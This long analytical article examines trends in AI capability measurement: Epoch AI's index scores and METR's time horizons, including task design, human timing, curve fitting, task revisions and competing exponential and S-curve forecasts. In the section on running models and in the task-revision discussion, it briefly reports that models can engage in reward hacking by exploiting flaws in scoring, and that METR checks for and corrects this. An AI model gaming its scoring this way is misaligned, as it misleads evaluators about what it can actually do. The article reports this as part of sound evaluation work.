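| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

The newer data weaken the idea that a one-time jump explains the whole speed-up, because the faster pace lasted 21 months. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older line. If the older line had continued to June 2026, the gap would have grown to about 18 points, with roughly three-quarters of it coming from the reasoning line's steeper slope.

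The two lines also help explain the early breakpoint in the first test. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model was released.

These scores also give little evidence that progress is still accelerating. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the pace had been increasing, the second figure should have been clearly higher. However, the comparison depends on the starting point, because starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the first figure to 11.5. A curve fitted to all 13 records bends upward slightly, with the yearly gain growing by about 2.6 points each year, but the standard error is about 2.5. The scores are therefore consistent with a constant pace or a mild continuing acceleration, but less so with a dramatic one.

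The rate of 6 points a year for other models is less secure, because a straight line describes them badly:

| Non-reasoning record | Released | ECI | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | −1.1 |
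| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | February 2025 | 135.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | +2.1 |

The scores start above the line, drop below it and end above it again, so these models were speeding up too. They gained almost nothing between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the step from 11 to 14 is much smaller than the headline comparison implies. The faster gains after Claude 3 Opus also mean that a real change of pace may have begun in the spring of 2024, as the first test found, before the jump from reasoning models.

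Much of the measured speed-up depends on GPT-4, which was an unusually large advance on earlier models. A trend that starts at such a high point will look slow. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, and if the true value were near the bottom of its 90% interval, the frontier would have gained more than 5 points in the year that now looks flat, and the 2024 speed-up among non-reasoning models would be smaller. The frontier clearly moved faster after 2024 than in the flat year after GPT-4. It is harder to say whether it moved twice as fast as the earlier long-run pace, because the answer depends on which model the series starts with.

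All three tests also depend on the index's S-shaped scoring curve, and the two-line comparisons all assume that a point gained near 160 means as much as a point gained near 125. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which could make the recent gains look larger or smaller compared with the early ones. None of the three tests refits the index with another curve to check whether the speed-up still appears.

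### The records of autumn 2026

Epoch AI extended its reasoning line to 1 January 2027, where it reaches 170. It also drew a band that should contain the next record with 90% probability. It calculated the band by refitting the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index and allowing for the usual scatter of records around the line. Comparing models released later with the band shows whether the trend held.

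OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The trend line for that day is at 165.3, with a band from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and another Epoch AI page gave 167 the same month. By November the score had risen to 169. All three scores are within the band, so Astra continued the trend.

Recent rates are uncertain because Astra's score varies between editions of the index. GPT-5 stays at 150 in every edition, and Astra came out almost 13 months later. A score of 166 for Astra implies a rise of 15 points a year since GPT-5, while 169 implies nearly 18. Some of the difference may come from new test results, and some probably comes from the change of method that Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI, the change moved the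 scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, but a point or two makes a large difference to a rate measured over a single year.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI scored it at 174, 5 points above Astra. The old line gives 168 for that day, and the top of the band is just under 174. The line does not reach 174 until April 2027, about five months after the release. Epoch AI called the jump notable but "just one data point".

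The comparison also mixes two editions of the index. Epoch AI fitted the line to scores from the older edition, but Fable 5.2's score comes from the newer one. If the newer edition raised Fable 5.2's score by the same 2 or 3 points as Astra's, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 or 172 on the older one. That would still be above the line, but only by about three months of progress and well within the band.

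The new method's treatment of perfect scores also adds to the uncertainty, an issue Tim H (2026) raised in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The index's S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the method needs a rule for models that answer everything correctly. That rule is most likely to affect the strongest models, whose scores determine whether the index shows that progress at the frontier has sped up.

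The newer method allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI estimated a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Astra's gains were also uneven. In September, Lee reported that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra therefore raised the top overall score but not the top software engineering score.

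Fable 5.2 could be an outlier, the start of a faster trend or another one-off jump, and only later records can show which. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, gave no clear sign of a further leap. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, still led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate composite of benchmarks. At a more ordinary setting, the leading models were tied.

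## How METR measures a time horizon

Epoch AI has to estimate both the difficulty of its tests and the ability of the models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, so it only has to estimate the models' ability. The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of the paper that introduced time horizons.

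### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work, such as choosing a file or completing a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
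| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended engineering for machine-learning research |

One SWAA task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip.

METR created the SWAA tasks because GPT-3 had failed every task in the other two sets. Without very short tasks, the series could not have gone back to 2019. The task writers did not look at any model's results while writing them, so they could not favour tasks that models tended to pass or fail.

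HCAST's designers aimed for realistic tasks, not the hardest possible ones. The full set has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that applies time horizons to models answering without written-out reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used about half of them in their paper, and METR added most of the rest in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. Difficulty still affects which tasks are included. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors acknowledged that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

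### Timing people

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They had about five years of experience on average. For HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the AI models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Across all three sets, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

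A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the models' results better. According to METR's note, using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%.

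METR handled two of the task sets differently. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to each attempt, which is longer than a two-second task itself.

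METR leaves out failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argued that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they could earn more. But dropping failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours. This would also make the models' horizons too short.

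*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The available data could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could make the doubling time wrong too.

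For 21 other tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times and relied on researchers' estimates. In the larger suite, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

### Running the models

METR tests a model inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's code and commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now runs each one six times. A scoring program marks each run as a success or failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run counts as a success if it reaches a set threshold, usually the target that the human baseliners had to meet.

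Before the main test, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. The scaffold can make some difference to the result. When METR changed its testing software, the measured horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. After the test, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the results.

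### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in human working time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from Epoch AI's formula. With base-2 logarithms, the difference in brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures.

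Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 8-minute task is log₂(120/8), or about 3.9, doublings shorter than the horizon. The model should therefore succeed with probability σ(0.6 × 3.9) = σ(2.34), or about 91%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
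| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than 120 minutes. That is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

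The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two numbers, h and β, so it isn't an independent measurement. Suppose the model improves only on long tasks, and the new fit has a horizon of 150 minutes and a flatter slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 22, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. In its note, METR warned of this effect and described the 80% horizon as originally something of an afterthought.

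Some families contain many similar tasks, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then counts three times as much as a family of one, rather than nine times.

METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change older models' horizons, but changing the tasks or their estimated lengths does. In Epoch AI's index, adding a new model can change older models' scores.

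The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

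This matters for judging acceleration because the best models crossed that range between early 2023 and late 2024, when a modest gain in ability could have lengthened their measured horizons a lot. The human times may be part of the reason. In the recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks that Kwa and colleagues watched, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

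### How certain each horizon is

Like Epoch AI, METR has used the bootstrap to calculate intervals, but it resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons from 10,000 resamples. Epoch AI's intervals cover 90%, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The intervals are wide. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to a METR note, it was unclear whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

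Much of this uncertainty is shared between models. If METR's tasks were unusually hard, every model's measured horizon would be too short, but the ratios between models' horizons would change less. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth trend than in any single horizon.

The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. That estimate assumes the errors in different tasks are independent. If METR's baseliners were all faster or all slower than usual by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of about 2.3.

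### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task must also be a single connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be divided among 1,000 people.

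A model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks about as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original series. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can predict the result much better than the 50% figure suggests.

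A time horizon also compares the model with a person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, which both its maintainers and outside contractors tried to fix. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The three models tested succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to much less than two hours of work by an employee who knows the project, although this test was very small.

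### Messier work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. None requires working with other people or agents, a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. In much office work, by contrast, a manager may not know exactly what they want, colleagues may disagree, and nobody may know for months whether a decision was right.

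Kwa and colleagues gave the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks one point for each of 16 kinds of "messiness" they had, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes, unclear scoring and the need to coordinate in real time. Among tasks of similar length, each point lowered models' success by roughly 8%. But models improved equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

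This is good evidence that mild messiness did not slow progress. We can infer little from it about very messy work, because the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messiness can also affect people and models differently. In one experiment, researchers made the task of finding a fact in a collection of documents messier by giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question called the report the "AR report", but its real name was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

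METR later tested work that depends more on judgement. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covered abilities that matter for AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

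Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to predict what AI can do in a company, but a weaker one to using it to track progress on METR's own tasks, which is all the method directly measures.

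### Other sets of tasks

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Horizons again grew exponentially but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The weaker models' horizons differed most between the two sets of tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and less than 1 minute on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified.

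The human times probably explain much of the difference. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues counted fixes estimated at under 15 minutes as 3.9 minutes long. Four of these fixes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take much longer than estimated, the weaker models' measured horizons are too short and growth looks too fast. The check therefore supports exponential growth more than any particular doubling time.

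In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields. Some benchmarks publish only overall scores, so METR developed a way to estimate horizons from those. On METR's own tasks, these estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's results. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

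In some fields, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. METR's note gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and the models' success rate. The note's author still did not know why.

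## How fast time horizons have been doubling

METR calculates doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the record models' horizons. METR calls its original 170 tasks Time Horizon 1 (TH1) and the 228 tasks it adopted in January 2026 Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). When METR introduced the new set, it published doubling times for three periods:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Yearly growth on TH1 | Yearly growth on TH1.1 |
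|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The brackets hold METR's confidence intervals. It gave none for the trends that start in 2024.

METR rounds the 196-day doubling time to seven months, the most often quoted figure. Reports of a four-month doubling time refer to more recent models, but journalists sometimes confuse the two. Newsroom America, for example, attached the four-month figure to METR's original chart.

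The WeirdML benchmark gives a similar recent rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long tasks take humans, not measured times, and puts the doubling time at roughly five months. That is about 152 days, which falls between METR's estimates of 131 and 165 days for the period since 2023. Those estimates are a fairer comparison than the seven-month METR figure its author used, because the WeirdML data start in June 2023.

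### Why revising the tasks changed the trend

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the instructions or human times of 53 others. It generally removed or altered tasks because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or scoring that a model could easily exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Two models show what this did to the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 749 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

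| | GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 8.5 minutes | 289 minutes | 34-fold | 5.1 | 147 days |
| TH1.1 | 3.6 minutes | 320 minutes | 89-fold | 6.5 | 116 days |

The revision added about 1.4 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which makes growth between them look faster. About 1.2 of those doublings come from GPT-4's lower horizon, and less than 0.2 from Opus 4.5's higher one. Some recent models did gain a lot, though. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

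METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. On the old tasks, the new software cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, but on the new tasks, the three models that METR tested both ways had nearly the same horizons with the old and new software. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old software for both sets of tasks, and its horizon still fell 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so apart from chance variation, that fall must come from the tasks.

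GPT-4's horizon also lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Slightly worse results in that range can therefore halve a fitted horizon.

METR considers the new tasks better overall, but it had no strict rule for choosing them and concluded that they probably measure a slightly different trend. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1 and TH1.1 share most of theirs.

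The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and combined their old horizons with new ones for later models. The new horizons are lower than the old ones in the middle of the series and higher at the end, which bends the trend upward without changing its average slope much. If the new tasks would also have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon, some of that bend comes from combining old and new measurements.

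### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software contained a mistake that made every model's success curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so strong models' horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short, and the two errors together exaggerated growth. Correcting the mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

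This affects the trend less than the individual horizons. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 116 days to 122.

*The Task Horizon*, by Poleg, reports a doubling time of about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's corrected results file, which covers models up to April 2026. The correction alone should have made both figures longer than the January estimates, but they are slightly shorter because the file also includes stronger models from early 2026. The estimate of 89 days since 2024 dates from before the correction.

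### How the start date changes the answer

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024. This pattern does not hold for later starting dates, so it does not show that growth keeps accelerating. The table gives the doubling time from each model to Claude Opus 4.5.

| Starting model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
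|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 172 days | 3.5 min | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (new version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 147 days | 3.6 min | 116 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 113 days | 5 min | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 115 days | 60 min | 113 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 137 days | 121 min | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 102 days | 214 min | 188 days |

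These figures use only the first and last model, whereas METR fits a line that also uses the records in between. They still show how much the doubling time depends on the starting model. On TH1.1, the two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon although they came out eight months apart. The doubling time is 151 days starting from the older version, which includes those eight months of almost no growth, and 116 days starting from the newer one.

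The shortest doubling time on TH1.1, 93 days, is measured from GPT-4o, whose horizon was estimated at 5 minutes, with an interval of 3 to 10 minutes. If GPT-4o's true horizon were 8 minutes, the doubling time would be 105 days. METR's estimates since 2024 start from about the same point, so they are also sensitive to error in the starting horizon.

The last row shows most clearly how much the measured doubling time depends on the tasks used. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the same models' horizons doubled every 102 days on the old tasks and every 188 days on the new ones. Growth in late 2025 would therefore appear to be speeding up on the old tasks but returning to its long-run pace on the new ones.

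Trends that start early can hide a real change because they average over years in which developers built models in quite different ways. But they are much less sensitive to mistakes in any one horizon. On TH1.1, halving Opus 4.5's horizon removes one doubling, which is about a seventh of the growth since GPT-4 but more than all of the growth since GPT-5. This is also why ErnestScribbler could find large errors in individual horizons but only small ones in the doubling time.

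Other critics have made the same distinction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the horizons show a trend over several years, but not that they show one over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the intervals around their horizons overlap substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. A few successes on those tasks could noticeably change the trend for the year.

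Forecasts depend heavily on the trend's start date. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher extended both the seven-month and four-month doubling trends to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. The faster trend reaches it by the end of 2027 and the slower one by the end of 2029. The researcher expected the faster trend to predict better, but called the exercise irresponsible.

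### A jump or a faster rate

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. His estimates appeared in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's was just over two hours.

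Greenblatt noted that the faster growth of 2025 could be a one-time jump at o3, with growth near its historical rate afterwards. The TH1 horizons available to him fit this well. They grew at a rate of one doubling every 68 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, and one every 204 days from o3 to GPT-5. The revision weakened this evidence, because horizons on TH1.1 doubled every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5, much faster than the historical rate.

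He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1 to about 7.5 hours by early February 2026. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours.

A forecaster who relied mainly on the long-run trend was surprised too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast made when the longest measured time horizon was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The older doubling time implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the author raised this to 24 in case progress sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast within the first two months of the year.

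Opus 4.6 alone is still weak evidence against a slower trend. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is close to what Greenblatt's doubling time implies. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine. Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public machine-learning tasks where the goal is the fastest or most efficient solution, and Anthropic had seen the same strength in other tests.

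METR's January revision also led to the stronger claim that time horizons were now growing about tenfold a year. This assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 months, a compromise between about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models from 2025 alone. A four-month doubling time would mean about eightfold growth a year, while METR's estimate of 89 days would mean about 17-fold growth.

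People who make this argument do not necessarily expect the faster pace to last. If it came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, it should slow once that training takes up a large share of companies' computing power, and the doubling time could return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even so, after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about 11 times longer than on the old trend, because they would have doubled 6.9 times instead of 3.4. A temporary speedup like this leaves the same lasting gain as a one-time jump in horizons.

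Attempts to date the change in trend have been inconclusive. Online analysts fitted two joined lines to METR's records and found, as Epoch AI did, that two lines scored better than one on the Bayesian information criterion. When they refitted the lines repeatedly, leaving out some of the records each time, half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before. Epoch AI's fit to METR's horizons put the break in October 2024.

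The analysts suggested several explanations for the break in the spring of 2024. Training models on human ratings of their answers began too early to explain it, since OpenAI was already doing this in 2022. Reasoning models came slightly too late, although fitting joined lines to data with a sudden jump can place the breakpoint before the jump, as it can for the ECI. Some participants suspected that companies were using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software for its time, would fit that explanation.

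The horizons alone cannot decide between these accounts. A Bayesian reanalysis makes the point in its title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

### The argument that growth is levelling off

All of these readings assume that horizons grow exponentially, at one rate or another. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the TH1 horizons of 15 record models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

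horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The other two numbers set how steeply the curve rises and when. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. After that, each month adds fewer minutes than the last. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

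They measured how well each curve fitted by its mean squared error in minutes. The square root of that error gives the typical miss:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

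The comparison favours the S-curve, which has a small error in minutes, because Ge and colleagues chose the curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Predicting 30 seconds for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes is a small error in minutes, even though the prediction is too low by a factor of ten. An S-curve with this inflection point that passes near the 2025 horizons makes roughly that mistake for GPT-4. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, and that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

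Another of METR's objections to S-curves is that their early part looks exponential. When the data show no slowdown, small changes in a few horizons can therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR saw no sign of a slowdown on its logarithmic chart.

### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two abilities. Base ability comes from the size of the model, its training data and its general training. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models get:

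horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. If each ability follows its own S-curve, reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has levelled off. The total may look like a single exponential even though neither part is growing exponentially any more. When reasoning levels off too, growth stops unless developers find a new source of improvement.

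The researchers proved a simplified version of this. They multiplied several S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, then more slowly as the curves level off one after another, and flattens once the last curve has leveled off.

The proof shows that a series of innovations can look like steady growth and then end, but it doesn't explain METR's trend since 2023. In the simplified model, the doubling time can only get longer, because every S-curve's percentage growth falls over time, but METR's doubling time got shorter. The full model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term switches on in September 2024, when it jumps and then grows fast. The speed-up therefore comes from the assumption that reasoning models are different, not from multiplying S-curves.

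When Ge and colleagues fitted the full model, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and said continued exponential growth was also plausible.

### What the horizons of 2026 showed

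New measurements soon exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. On TH1, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had 109 in July, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out, but the interval began at 110 minutes, so the result was not decisive. METR then measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is more than twice the ceiling.

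Opus 4.6's horizon was measured on TH1.1, where recent models tend to get longer horizons than they did on the previous version. GPT-5's horizon rose the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to a little over five hours, which is still below Opus 4.6's horizon.

The two-component model did better because it predicted fast growth until the middle of 2026, but its forecast was also too low. The last horizon in its data was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth from there at METR's long-run rate would give about 6.4 hours by July 2026, or 10 hours with the same allowance for the new tasks. Opus 4.6 had passed both figures by February. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

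The predicted plateau did not appear in the second half of the year either. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results from an expanded set of tasks, some far longer than any in the original set. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

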